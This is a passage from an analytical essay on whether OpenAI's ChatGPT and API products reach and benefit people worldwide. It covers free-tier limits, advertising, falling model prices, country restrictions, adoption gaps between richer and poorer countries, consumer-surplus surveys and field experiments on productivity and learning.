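OpenAI changes these terms often. In late September 2026 it cut the $200 plan's allowance, then reversed the cut a month later.

### What free users get

OpenAI used to give free users a small number of messages with its best model, then switch them to a smaller one. It did this with GPT-4o in 2024 and with GPT-5 in August 2025. According to Engadget's *ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI lifted the cap on text chats for Free and Go users in August 2026, but limited free accounts to its smallest model, Luna, then in its GPT-5.6 version. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Free Tier FAQ* still allows the company to intervene against abuse, and sets separate limits for images, uploads and other tools.

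For many people this is a good trade. TechRepublic's *What Is Free on ChatGPT in 2026?* (2026) suggests that many may not need to pay, since the free version also searches the web, analyses data and does some "deep research" (long reports compiled from many web pages). But it differs from the deal Altman described in 2024, when the free tool was the company's newest.

How far the free model lags depends on the measure. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs GPT-5.6 Luna* gives Astra 61 points and the older Luna 52 on an index that combines nine tests, including coding and science questions. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Luna, which does better than its predecessor on benchmarks, and GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. The score of 52 is also for Luna at its highest reasoning effort, and an everyday free chat may use much less. The nine-point difference is therefore a rough guide, but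 it suggests that the gap is real and not huge.

The gap in cost is far wider. Artificial Analysis found that an average task at the models' lowest effort settings cost 1 cent with GPT-5.6 Luna and 46 cents with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's usage limits imply nearly the same ratio. Its *ChatGPT Business models and limits* lists 5 to 45 Astra messages every five hours in Codex for a Standard seat, or 250 to 2,000 Luna messages. OpenAI can answer more than 40 people with Luna for the cost of answering one with Astra, which is why it can afford to leave text chats uncapped.

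The larger difference between free and paid plans is in agents. In September 2026, OpenAI launched agents called dots, but only for Pro and some business customers. Each dot ran on Astra and had its own computer in the cloud. A dot can watch for a rise in an internet bill and look for a better deal, or keep searching for a flat within a budget (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). A free user can ask Luna how to do these things but has to do most of them alone.

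On December 2 OpenAI extended dots to the $20 plan. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes how it cut the cost. A month earlier Adam Fry, who runs ChatGPT's consumer business, had called dots "compute-heavy" and said that offering them to the masses would take a breakthrough in efficiency. OpenAI then began sending different tasks to different models, so that dots no longer needed GPT-6 Astra for everything. It also released GPT-6.2 Sol, which it says costs about a seventh as much as Astra in its own test of harder everyday tasks, such as booking a class. The lowest price for access to dots fell from $100 to $20 in nine weeks. Dots could plausibly reach free users the same way, since OpenAI has often introduced features on its more expensive plans and later added them to cheaper ones.

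### Who pays for the free version

Every message from a free user costs OpenAI money. Training a model costs the same however many people use it, but running it adds a cost with each use. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, discusses this point in a reply to the philosopher Toby Ord. Subscribers and business customers cover part of the cost of free use, and advertisers have covered some more since February 2026.

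Investors make up the difference between what OpenAI earns and what it spends. Forlini cites a report in The Information that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, more than it had planned. She also cites the Financial Times on OpenAI's trouble raising $20 billion, even after it lowered both the sum and the valuation it was asking for. Part of this money subsidizes users, but some also pays for training new models and securing computing power for later years. Today's prices and limits therefore depend partly on investors' willingness to keep funding the losses. If they stop, OpenAI will have to raise prices, tighten limits, show more ads or find much cheaper ways to run its models. Free users have no contract that protects them from higher prices, tighter limits or more ads.

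### Advertising

Altman called advertising a "last resort" in 2024. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would try it anyway on the Free and Go plans, and OpenAI presented ads as a way of keeping ChatGPT available at free and affordable prices. It set itself five principles:

- Mission alignment: advertising should pay for wider access to AI.
- Answer independence: ads don't influence ChatGPT's answers, and they appear separately with a label.
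- Conversation privacy: advertisers never see anyone's chats and receive only totals, such as the number of clicks.
- Choice and control: users can dismiss ads, switch off personalisation or pay for a plan without ads.
- Long-term value: OpenAI doesn't optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT and puts their trust ahead of revenue.

Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, defended the decision at the World Economic Forum in Davos the same month. She said OpenAI's mission was to build AGI for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay". This is the most direct link anyone at the company has drawn between a business decision and the Charter's word "all". Her argument has some force, because a service that charged everyone $20 a month would shut out most of the world.

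But advertisers pay to reach people with money to spend. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that ads went first to the United States, then to Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and by August to the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea. A user in Malawi would bring in very little. So Friar's argument works if OpenAI spends ad revenue from richer countries on users in poorer ones, which none of the five principles obliges it to do. The arrangement is also awkward for Go subscribers, who pay and still see ads.

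OpenAI began testing ads on February 9 with logged-in adults. It picks an ad by matching what advertisers submit with the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the ads the user has responded to. Someone looking for recipes might see an ad for a meal kit. Ads are not supposed to appear near sensitive subjects such as health or politics, or to users OpenAI believes are under 18. In February, free users could turn ads off by accepting fewer messages a day.

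Critics of free media have long complained that the audience becomes the product. For ChatGPT, this complaint covers two worries. Advertisers' money might influence the answers, so that a question about back pain leads to a particular mattress. Or the answers might stay unbiased while OpenAI gradually redesigns the product to hold people's attention and learn more about what they might buy. Advertising gives OpenAI a reason to increase use, because ad revenue grows with it, while a subscriber who pays $20 and rarely logs in costs little to serve. OpenAI could also learn a lot about its users, because people tell a chatbot things they wouldn't type into a search engine.

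Zoë Hitzig, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI as the test began, was mainly worried about the second danger. She wrote in the New York Times that she expected the first ads to follow the principles but doubted that later ones would, because the company was building a business with strong incentives to override its own rules. She also argued that there were ways to avoid excluding the poor without relying on ads. For example, a company that replaces paid staff with AI could pay a surcharge that funds free access for everyone else.

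OpenAI's reply to the first worry is that it keeps the system that chooses ads separate from the one that writes answers. Its reply to the second is the promise not to optimise for time spent, which is harder for outsiders to check. That promise has also become less prominent. Under the heading "Long-term value" in the February post, OpenAI didn't repeat it and wrote instead about ads that help people discover products they'll love. OpenAI didn't withdraw the promise, though, and the post refers back to the January principles.

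By late March, OpenAI reported "no impact on consumer trust metrics" and said that few people dismissed the ads, but it gave no figures. Trust is a poor measure of this harm, because a user who gets a subtly worse answer can't see the better one. In October, OpenAI added a feature for trying on clothes virtually and extended its money-management tool, which connects to users' bank accounts, to free users in the US. Neither is advertising, and both may be useful, but they bring more of people's buying decisions into a product that earns money from ads. This is roughly the drift Hitzig predicted, though it isn't proof of it, since a company without ads might have built the same features.

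### What a million words cost

OpenAI prices its API by the token, a fragment of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. It charges separately for the text sent to a model (input) and the text the model generates (output), and output usually costs more.

For a model to read a million words of customer letters and write 100,000 words of summaries, it must process about 1.33 million input tokens and produce 133,000 output tokens. In 2021, the job would have cost $88 with Davinci, the largest version of GPT-3, for which OpenAI charged $60 per million tokens of either kind. GPT-4 launched in March 2023 at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens, which would have brought the job to $48. In November 2026, the strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, costs $8 and $40 according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026), so the same job would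 cost about $16. It would cost about 20 cents with Luna, the cheapest model in the GPT-6 family, which *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models* (Franzen, 2026) lists at 10 cents and 50 cents.

| Date | Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GPT-3 Davinci | $60 / $60 | $88.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | $30 / $60 | $48.00 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $16.00 |
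| November 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.20 |

The job costs 440 times less with Luna than it did with Davinci, and Luna would do it far better. Davinci could take in only about 1,500 words at a time and often lost track of the subject. Between the strongest model of 2021 and the strongest today, the cost has fallen by a factor of five and a half. These figures exclude the hidden reasoning that newer models do before they answer. OpenAI bills that reasoning as output, so the real cost with Astra would be higher than $16.

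OpenAI told Franzen that Luna's price is permanent and credited better methods for running the models and for caching, which stores the results of processing text so that a model needn't process the same text again. It had already cut the prices of GPT-5.6 models in July. Competition, not generosity, was probably the main reason for the low prices. When GPT-6 Luna came out, Meta and Xiaomi were both selling small models for less, and open-weight models, which any company can host, make it hard for anyone to charge much for routine work.

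### The price of a capability and the price of the newest model

AI is getting cheaper in the sense that a fixed level of ability reliably costs less each year, but the price of the best available model does not reliably fall.

To measure how quickly language models were getting cheaper to use, Epoch AI tracked the cost of matching an older model's score on six benchmarks. The price of answering a set of PhD-level science questions as well as GPT-4 fell by a factor of 40 per year. Across different benchmarks and performance levels, the yearly drop ranged from a factor of 9 to a factor of 900. The steepest drops came in the last year Epoch studied, ending in March 2025, and Epoch warned that they might not last.

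Other methods give lower figures. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measured the cost of running whole benchmarks, which reflects how many tokens a model uses as well as the price of each. It found that the price of a given level of performance fell roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. It also cites an earlier study by Erol and colleagues in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics questions but only 3.23-fold on a harder set. This spread suggests caution about any single figure, but even the lowest of these rates would cut the cost of a $100 job to about $10 in two years.

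Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices fell about 600-fold overall from 2020 to 2026. The price of economy models halved every 1.10 years and that of mid-range models every 1.55 years. This is compatible with Epoch's 40-fold figure, even though a halving time of 1.10 years means a fall of less than half each year. Du tracked the price of whatever counted as an economy model at the time, and the economy model of 2026 is much better than that of 2023, so buyers have received some of the progress as better models and the rest as lower prices.

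Prices for OpenAI's most capable models have risen as well as fallen. The million-word job would have cost $120 with GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, and only $3 with GPT-5 six months later. With GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, it cost $20. OODA Loop noted that Astra's price per token at launch was two and a half times that of GPT-5.6 Sol, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that an average task at maximum effort cost only about 60% more, because Astra used fewer tokens. OpenAI cut Astra's price by a fifth with version 6.2. Gundlach and colleagues note more generally that much of the recent progress on hard benchmarks has required more expensive models.

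People with little money can therefore expect a good deal from OpenAI's promise if they're content with models that were the best a year or two ago. Whether those models are good enough depends on the use. A model that could explain a medical letter well two years ago still can. But being a year behind may be a serious handicap in a dispute with someone who has the newest model, or in a market where others use it to find customers, even if the older model is cheap.

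The supply of AI chips also affects how widely OpenAI can offer its products. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, while the computing used to train leading language models was growing 5-fold a year. Companies can use the same chips to train their next model or to serve the public, so more hardware doesn't necessarily mean more computing for free users.

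### Special offers

OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Go in India in August 2025 for 399 rupees a month, less than $5. That November it began giving the plan free for a year to anyone in India who signed up, so the first free years were due to end in November 2026. It launched Go worldwide in January 2026. Subscribers also need a way to pay, and many people have no credit card. In October 2026 OpenAI began accepting MoMo, a popular mobile wallet, in Vietnam.

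OpenAI has also made deals with institutions. Estonia agreed in 2025 to give secondary-school students a version of ChatGPT made for education, starting with the tenth and eleventh grades. California State University bought the same product for more than 460,000 students. American schoolteachers can use a special version free until June 2027. In August 2025, OpenAI offered ChatGPT to US federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. The Rosalind Academic Plan gives approved laboratories up to 30 business seats free for up to 12 months, but so far only laboratories at American universities can apply.

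These programmes widen access, and a school can reach children whose parents would never subscribe. Most of the programmes are temporary, though. During a free year, people and institutions come to rely on a product before they know what it will cost them, and software companies have sold to schools that way for decades. OpenAI also decides which countries and professions to favour. The US government can afford to pay, so its dollar-a-year deal makes more sense as a way to win a customer than as help for people who can't.

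### Who can't use what

OpenAI's list of supported countries has long left out China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, which together have about a fifth of the world's people. In July 2024 it also began blocking API traffic from unlisted places. American sanctions explain part of this, and China's censorship would keep ChatGPT out anyway, so OpenAI couldn't fix it alone. But a plan to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI has to include these people. Elsewhere the barrier may only be a delay, as when Dots reached Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area two months after their American launch.

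Some capabilities go only to users whom OpenAI has vetted. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, requires what the company calls trusted-access approval, even for laboratories that have won free seats. Customers of OpenAI's cloud security service can use its Daybreak Blue models only inside that service. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 with tighter safeguards, which the company says may hinder some legitimate security testing. There are good reasons for these restrictions. GPT-Rosalind poses much the same problem as the drug-discovery tool that Seger and colleagues described, and a model that finds holes in software can help attackers exploit them before defenders fix them. But people without access have to rely on approved users to pass on the benefits of such models.

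At first, only OpenAI can use its strongest models. It released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations before subscribers, according to the announcement that Willison quotes, which didn't list the free plan. The wait can be much longer. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release anything that strong for many months. Safety testing takes time, so a careful company should want some delay, but the delay also gives OpenAI a head start that subscribers can't buy. In July 2026 OpenAI said that more capable models were helping its technical staff find the next improvements in performance and cost.

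## Whom do the products reach, and what do users gain?

Altman told OpenAI's developer conference on September 29, 2026, that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT every week, as Rocha (2026) reports in *1,2 mil milhões de pessoas usam o ChatGPT todas as semanas*. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in the summer of 2025 and 900 million in late February 2026. According to CTV News, OpenAI had expected to pass a billion earlier in the year but faced stronger competition.

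The world has about 8.3 billion people, and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, estimated in 2025 that six billion of them were online. Roughly one person in seven therefore uses ChatGPT in a typical week, or one in five of those with an internet connection. Few products have spread so quickly. But OpenAI wants to give everyone on Earth a personal AGI, and most people still don't use its chatbot weekly after almost four years of free access.

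The number of users is uncertain. Microsoft estimates from anonymised data on its own software that 18.8% of people aged 15 to 64 used a generative AI product in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Thai news site RYT9 (2026). That is about a billion people, fewer than OpenAI counts for ChatGPT alone. The World Bank's *Making AI work* (2026) puts the monthly users of generative AI at over three billion. The figures differ partly because OpenAI's is a few months newer than Microsoft's and has no upper age limit, one person can have two accounts, and a monthly count is higher than a weekly one. But these differences are unlikely to account for two billion people, and no outside auditor has published a check of OpenAI's figure.

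### Do the users mirror the world's workforce?

In its June 2026 public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) said that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over, "mirroring the broader global workforce". It offered this as a sign of its commitment to making the technology freely accessible.

OpenAI's comparison of users earning below and above $100,000 is far too weak to support its claim. A group in which 49% of people earned more than $100,000 would pass the test, yet it would be richer than the workforce of any country. About three-quarters of full-time workers in the United States earn less than $100,000, as do well over nine in ten workers worldwide, so almost any product sold to the general public has more customers below that line than above it. OpenAI hasn't published a more useful comparison, which would divide users in each country into income bands and compare them with the local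 workforce.

In the same passage, OpenAI wrote that it has more users than any other AI platform both under and over 30. One would expect this of the largest platform, whatever the age of its typical user. OpenAI's remaining claim, that as many women as men use its tools, is more informative because early users were mostly men.

### What people do with ChatGPT

The most detailed evidence comes from *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI economists and David Deming of Harvard. It followed the consumer product from its launch to July 2025, when about 10% of the world's adults had adopted it. Zoë Hitzig, a co-author, later resigned from OpenAI over its advertising plans.

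The researchers never read anyone's messages. An automated system removed personal details from a large random sample of conversations, and language models then sorted the messages by topic and purpose. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that the whole analysis covered 1.5 million conversations. To estimate the share of women, the team checked users' first names against lists of typically male and female names. About 80% of the names they could classify were typically male in the first months after launch, but by June 2025 slightly more than half were typically female. Names are an imperfect guide to gender, but misclassified names alone can't explain such a large change.

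Use for work grew, but use outside work grew faster. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT*, a commentary on the paper's methods, notes that the share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in 2024 to 73% a year later. Nearly 80% of conversations sought practical guidance, information or help with writing. By mid-2025, users were sending over 18 billion messages a week, an average of about 26 each. At work they mostly wanted help with writing, more often to improve their own text than to produce new text.

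These results partly support Altman's 2024 description of the mission, in which he expected people to use AI to make things that benefit everyone. The sample suggests that most people use ChatGPT as an adviser. Someone who learns how to fix a boiler or what a blood test means gains personally, and this counts towards "the benefit of all" if enough people can do it. But this benefit is more private than the one Altman had in mind.

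The study excluded business accounts, so it understates how much people use ChatGPT for work. It also excluded users under 18 and those who had opted out of sharing their conversations for training. Only OpenAI has the conversations, so outsiders can't repeat the analysis. OpenAI also concluded that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right", which no usage data could establish. Rapid adoption shows that people want access, but calling it a right implies that somebody has a duty to provide it, and OpenAI's terms don't guarantee it to free users.

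### Is the gap between rich and poor countries closing?

Chatterji and colleagues found that adoption grew faster in poorer countries. According to OpenAI's post on the study, by May 2025 it was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. Microsoft, by contrast, reports that the gap between richer countries (the "Global North") and poorer ones (the "Global South") has widened in every period it has measured. Microsoft's figures up to the first quarter of 2026 come from its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), and those for the second quarter from ifeng's *微软报告* (2026).

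| Period | World | Global North | Global South | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 15.1% | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 |
| Second half of 2025 | 16.3% | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 17.8% | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 18.8% | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 |

Both findings can be true. A country that goes from 1% to 2% has doubled its use, while one that goes from 40% to 45% has grown by an eighth but widened its lead in percentage points. In Microsoft's data, proportional growth over the whole period was nearly the same in both regions, at about 26% in the North and 24% in the South. The studies also measure different things, since Microsoft's includes every generative AI product.

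About four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in the South, so Microsoft's percentages imply that around two-thirds of AI users live there. OpenAI could fairly cite this as evidence of global reach, but a resident of the North is still nearly twice as likely to use AI as one in the South, and that ratio has hardly changed during a year of falling prices and free offers.

AI use varies widely between countries, which the averages don't show. In the first quarter of 2026, 70.1% of working-age people used AI in the United Arab Emirates and 63.4% in Singapore, but only 31.3% in the United States, which ranked 21st, just behind Hungary and Taiwan. The share was 12.4% in Thailand and 23.1% in South Africa, which ranked above every other African country Microsoft measured, as Davison (2026) notes in *SA's AI future is leaving millions behind*. A country evidently doesn't need to build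 AI, or to be as rich as the US, for its people to use it widely.

Microsoft's estimates are uncertain. The company measures activity on its own software and adjusts for its share of each country's devices, for internet access and for population. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) notes that countries with too little data are given a regional average, and that coverage is thin in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Many people in poor countries go online only by phone, where Microsoft has much less data on their activity. A rise of one or two points in a single country may mean little, but the gap between North and South is too large and persistent to dismiss in the same way.

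### Who is missing, and why

The most basic obstacle is the lack of an internet connection or electricity. Microsoft reports that 90.1% of people in the Global North have internet access, compared with 65.7% in the Global South. For electricity, the figures are 98.1% and 88.9%. In an earlier report, *Understanding global AI diffusion* (2025), Microsoft estimated that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to take part in an AI economy.

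But internet access explains only part of the gap. If people in the South were online at the Northern rate, and the newly connected used AI as much as those already online, AI use in the South would have been about 21% in early 2026 instead of 15.4%, which closes a little under half of the gap. This rough estimate is probably too high, because the last people to come online tend to be poorer and less educated than those online now. Microsoft's usage estimates are also adjusted for internet access, so some of the link between access and use is built into them.

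The GSMA, the trade body of mobile operators, has found that far more people live within range of a mobile network but stay offline than live outside it, and that the price of a phone is one of the main reasons. Skills matter as well. Microsoft estimates that 70.1% of people in the North have basic digital skills, compared with 48.2% in the South. OpenAI can make ChatGPT free, but the user still needs a phone, a data plan and enough confidence to type a question and judge the reply.

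Language was once a serious obstacle even in some rich countries. In Microsoft's comparison of OpenAI's models on a broad knowledge test, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70% in English and 50% in Japanese in 2023. Two years later, GPT-5 scored 85% in English and 87% in Japanese on a harder version of the test. Over roughly the period when the later models came out, AI use rose by 34% in Japan and 43% in South Korea, and Microsoft believes the models' better language skills were a main cause. The timing fits, but use was rising almost everywhere, and Japan was also putting new national AI policies into effect.

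Japanese also has an enormous amount of text for models to learn from. Microsoft's broader evidence comes from a test in 14 of the roughly 7,000 languages that people speak, including Swahili and Yoruba. Speech could eventually help people who can't read, if the models understand their language.

Law and company policy exclude other people, including those in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer its products. Some of them use AI anyway. Iran and Russia were among the fifteen countries where Microsoft found the fastest growth in AI use, at 31% and 25%, though its data for both are poor. Users there may be reaching ChatGPT through a connection that hides their location, or they may be using other companies' models. In the second case, AI is reaching people who have so far gained nothing from OpenAI's promise.

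The World Bank's article *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* recommends that developing countries adapt cheap "small AI" for particular tasks to local languages and needs. The World Bank doubts that giving everyone the most advanced system is the answer. The article lists weak management and institutions as obstacles, along with poor electricity supply and connectivity. For example, a better diagnosis does little for patients if their clinic has no drugs. If the World Bank is right, a personal AGI would help people in places with these problems less than OpenAI expects until someone fixes them.

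### What access is worth to users

A free product has no price to show its value, so economists ask people how much they would have to be paid to give it up. The answers give an estimate of consumer surplus, the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, surveyed American users in July 2025 and March 2026. They offered each person one sum, drawn at random from seven between $1 and $500, to go without all AI tools for a month, and the person answered yes or no.

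From the answers they estimated the share of users who would refuse each sum. They modelled the chance of accepting as a logistic function of the logarithm of the offer, so going from $10 to $20 has the same effect on the odds as going from $100 to $200. The median value is the sum that half of users would accept. The mean is the area under the curve of refusals, up to $500. In March 2026 the mean was $124.50 a month. Multiplied by 115 million adult users and twelve months, it comes to $172 billion a year, compared with $116 billion in July 2025.

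The estimates keep rising. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the team's first estimate, $97 billion for 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* gives the newest, $183 billion for July 2026. Since March the growth has come from new users, while the average value per user has fallen slightly.

These are large sums for products that most people use for free. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare them with a forecast that consumers worldwide would spend $14.2 billion on generative AI in 2025. American users alone apparently gained about twelve times as much as the companies took in from consumers everywhere.

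The benefit is very unevenly spread, however. In March 2026, the median user valued the tools at $11.48 a month, less than a tenth of the mean. If every user had valued them at the median, the total would have been about $16 billion instead of $172 billion. The contrast was even sharper in December 2024, when a smaller survey found a median of 52 cents, meaning that half of users would have given up every AI tool for a month for that amount or less. The same researchers estimated a surplus of $97 billion for that year.

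Some of the people who value AI most use it heavily. The median valuation was $36.90 a month higher among regular users than among infrequent ones, and people who used AI at work valued it more. Men valued it more than women did. Having a university degree or living in a city made no significant difference, and income made only a small one. So among Americans who already use AI, the gains don't simply follow existing advantages, which is one of the more encouraging results for OpenAI's reading of its promise.

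The total also depends on the researchers' choices. Twelve per cent of respondents turned down $500, but the calculation caps the value of the tools at $500 per person. A higher cap would raise the estimate, perhaps by a lot. But respondents neither gave anything up nor received any money, and people often overstate their attachment to a product when the choice is hypothetical. The rise from one survey to the next is more reliable than the level, because the same bias probably affects each survey.

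It is also hard to credit OpenAI with the full $124.50, because the question was about losing all AI tools at once. The average respondent used 2.6 of them, and 81% used ChatGPT. A person who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini or Claude and would lose very little of that value. Most of the surplus comes from the existence of several good chatbots, and OpenAI can claim credit for it mainly to the extent that it pushed its rivals to offer theirs.

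The surveys also cover only people in the United States. Running them in poorer countries would raise another problem, because the amount people demand for giving up the tool depends on how much money they have. Twenty dollars is an hour's pay for many Americans and more than a week's income for many people in Malawi. A Malawian farmer might find the tool more useful than an American does and still accept less to give it up. A worldwide total in dollars would therefore give an improvement in a poor person's life less weight than the same improvement in a rich person's, which fits badly with a promise to benefit all.

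### How much of the value innovators keep

The strongest economic support for treating access as the benefit comes from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), by the economist William Nordhaus. It estimates how much of the value of new technology went to innovators as profit above a normal return on investment, in American businesses outside farming from 1948 to 2001. Innovators initially captured about 7% of the value, but competition eroded these profits by around 20% a year, so they kept about 2.2% over the life of an innovation. Almost all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who cite the paper, give the innovators' share as around 3%.

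If AI follows this pattern, how widely a company spreads the technology matters much more than what it does with its profits. A firm that gave away all its extra profit but reached half as many people would do far more harm than good. On this view, technologies have always benefited people mainly through low prices, and OpenAI returned to the norm when it turned from redistribution to products.

The evidence on generative AI is consistent with this so far. The companies received at most 8% of the combined $14.2 billion in revenue and $172 billion in surplus, before subtracting their costs. Investors' subsidies account for some of what users gain.

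Whether the pattern will last is less certain. Nordhaus's 2% is an average, and some innovators have kept far more. The average was low because competitors could copy innovations. AI companies also copy each other quickly, and open-weight models hold prices down, but a company whose AI could improve itself faster than others could imitate it would face much less of this pressure. Nordhaus also left out the normal return on capital, which is substantial for an industry that needs hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. His "consumers" are everybody who buys things, so a technology could pass on 98% of its value to them and still leave out people who can't buy it.

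### Who gains in practice

Surveys measure what people think a tool is worth to them, but experiments can test whether it helps. In *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that randomised trials and other studies now cover customer support, software development, legal analysis, writing and education. Most of these studies come from rich countries and test a tool on a well-defined task.

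The best-known study is *Generative AI at Work* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, which covered 5,172 customer-support agents, most of them in the Philippines. Their company introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats with customers. It did this in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had the assistant with those still waiting for it. Agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. The least experienced and least skilled improved by about 30%, while the best agents became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had learned from past conversations which replies worked, so it probably passed the best agents' habits on to the others.

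This supports the argument for access, because the people who started out behind gained most. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) had found the same in an online experiment with 453 professionals. Those given ChatGPT finished short writing tasks about 40% faster, with better results, and the weaker writers caught up with the stronger ones. Neither study shows that workers earned more as a result. In the call centres, the employer chose the tool and received the extra output.

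*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Nicholas Otis and colleagues, reports a different result from Kenya. The researchers gave a random half of 640 small-business owners an assistant that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide. On average, the assistant had no detectable effect on revenue or profit. But owners whose businesses were doing well before the experiment did about 15% better, while those who had been struggling did about 8% worse.

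Both groups of owners asked similar questions and received similar advice, but they differed in which suggestions they chose and how they carried them out. The owner of a failing shop might follow generic advice to cut prices and advertise more, and lose money the shop couldn't spare. The results for the two groups are less certain than the average, as is usual when a sample is divided, and GPT-4 is a much weaker model than the ones people use now. A better model may give a struggling owner better advice, but the owner would still have to decide what to do with it.

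In the call centres, the assistant proposed an answer to a narrow question, and both the agent and the customer could quickly tell whether it worked. The Kenyan owners had an open-ended tool and had to judge its advice for themselves, which is much closer to what a free ChatGPT account offers. OpenAI argues that people know their own problems best. That may have been true of the Kenyan owners but not enough, because they also had to tell good advice from bad.

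Support can change what users gain. In Edo State, Nigeria, the World Bank tested a six-week after-school programme in which pupils practised English with Microsoft Copilot, which also ran on GPT-4. Teachers guided every session. Pupils in the programme scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than those outside it, a large gain for such a short course. Girls gained more than boys, although pupils who started with better marks also gained more. The experiment tested the model together with a teacher, a classroom and working computers, which a ChatGPT account does not provide.

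Evidence about whole economies has been slower to appear. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas originally wrote that the gains found in individual studies weren't yet visible in national statistics, but in March 2026 he saw signs of them in revised American figures. If those gains are real, they also benefit people who don't use AI, at least where higher productivity leads to cheaper goods or better pay.

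### Harms to users

Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate leaves out costs such as "digital addiction" and the loss of expertise. Worse, their method counts addiction as a benefit, because someone who can't stop using a chatbot will demand a great deal of money to go without it.

Even without addiction, people may value a product partly because others have it. In 2023, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that American students wanted about $59 to leave TikTok for a month while everyone else stayed, but on average would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave together. AI may work similarly in some settings. A student whose classmates all write essays with ChatGPT would lose out by giving it up, but might still prefer a class where nobody had it. Nobody has run the same test for chatbots on a comparable scale, so it isn't clear how much of the $183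 billion reflects this kind of value.

There is direct evidence that chatbots can harm learning. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand secondary-school pupils in Turkey help with mathematics practice. One group used a plain GPT-4 chatbot, another used a version that gave hints and withheld answers, and a third had only their books. Pupils with the plain chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than the group with books, but scored 17% worse than that group on a later exam taken without the tools. Pupils who had received hints did about as well on the exam as the group with books.

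Many of the pupils with the plain chatbot had asked it for the answers. They presumably liked it, and in a survey they might have put a high price on keeping it. OpenAI has since added a study mode to ChatGPT that asks questions and guides the user towards a solution. This is a sensible response, but pupils can switch the mode off.

The evidence on emotional harm is weaker. In a four-week trial with 981 people, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found that those who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier at the end and to see less of other people. Participants decided for themselves how long to chat, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. OpenAI also estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share of today's users would be about 1.8 million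 people a week. ChatGPT didn't necessarily make any of them worse, and may have steered some towards help. But so many people in crisis use it that even a rare failure can affect thousands of them.

### What counts as a user

Anyone who sends ChatGPT one message in a week counts as a weekly user, so OpenAI's figure of 1.2 billion includes people who ask for a single recipe as well as people who run a business with it. A more revealing figure from the same conference, reported in Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026), is that a little over 35 million people a week, about 3% of all users, use ChatGPT Work and Codex, the tools that carry out longer tasks. If agents are the part of today's products that most resembles a personal AGI, OpenAI has so far brought it to fewer than one person in 200 worldwide.

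The share will probably grow, because OpenAI now includes some use of both tools in the free plan. Judging how far the benefits have spread would require knowing how often people in each country use ChatGPT, which model answers them, and whether they are better off afterwards. OpenAI has the data for the first two. Measuring the third would take experiments like the one in Kenya, repeated with current models and in many more places.

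User counts can also be too low, because they leave out people whom an institution helps by using OpenAI's models, such as the farmers Digital Green advises. An adviser who uses ChatGPT to help 500 farmers counts as one user, and so does a pupil who copies a single answer.

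## Who receives the profits?

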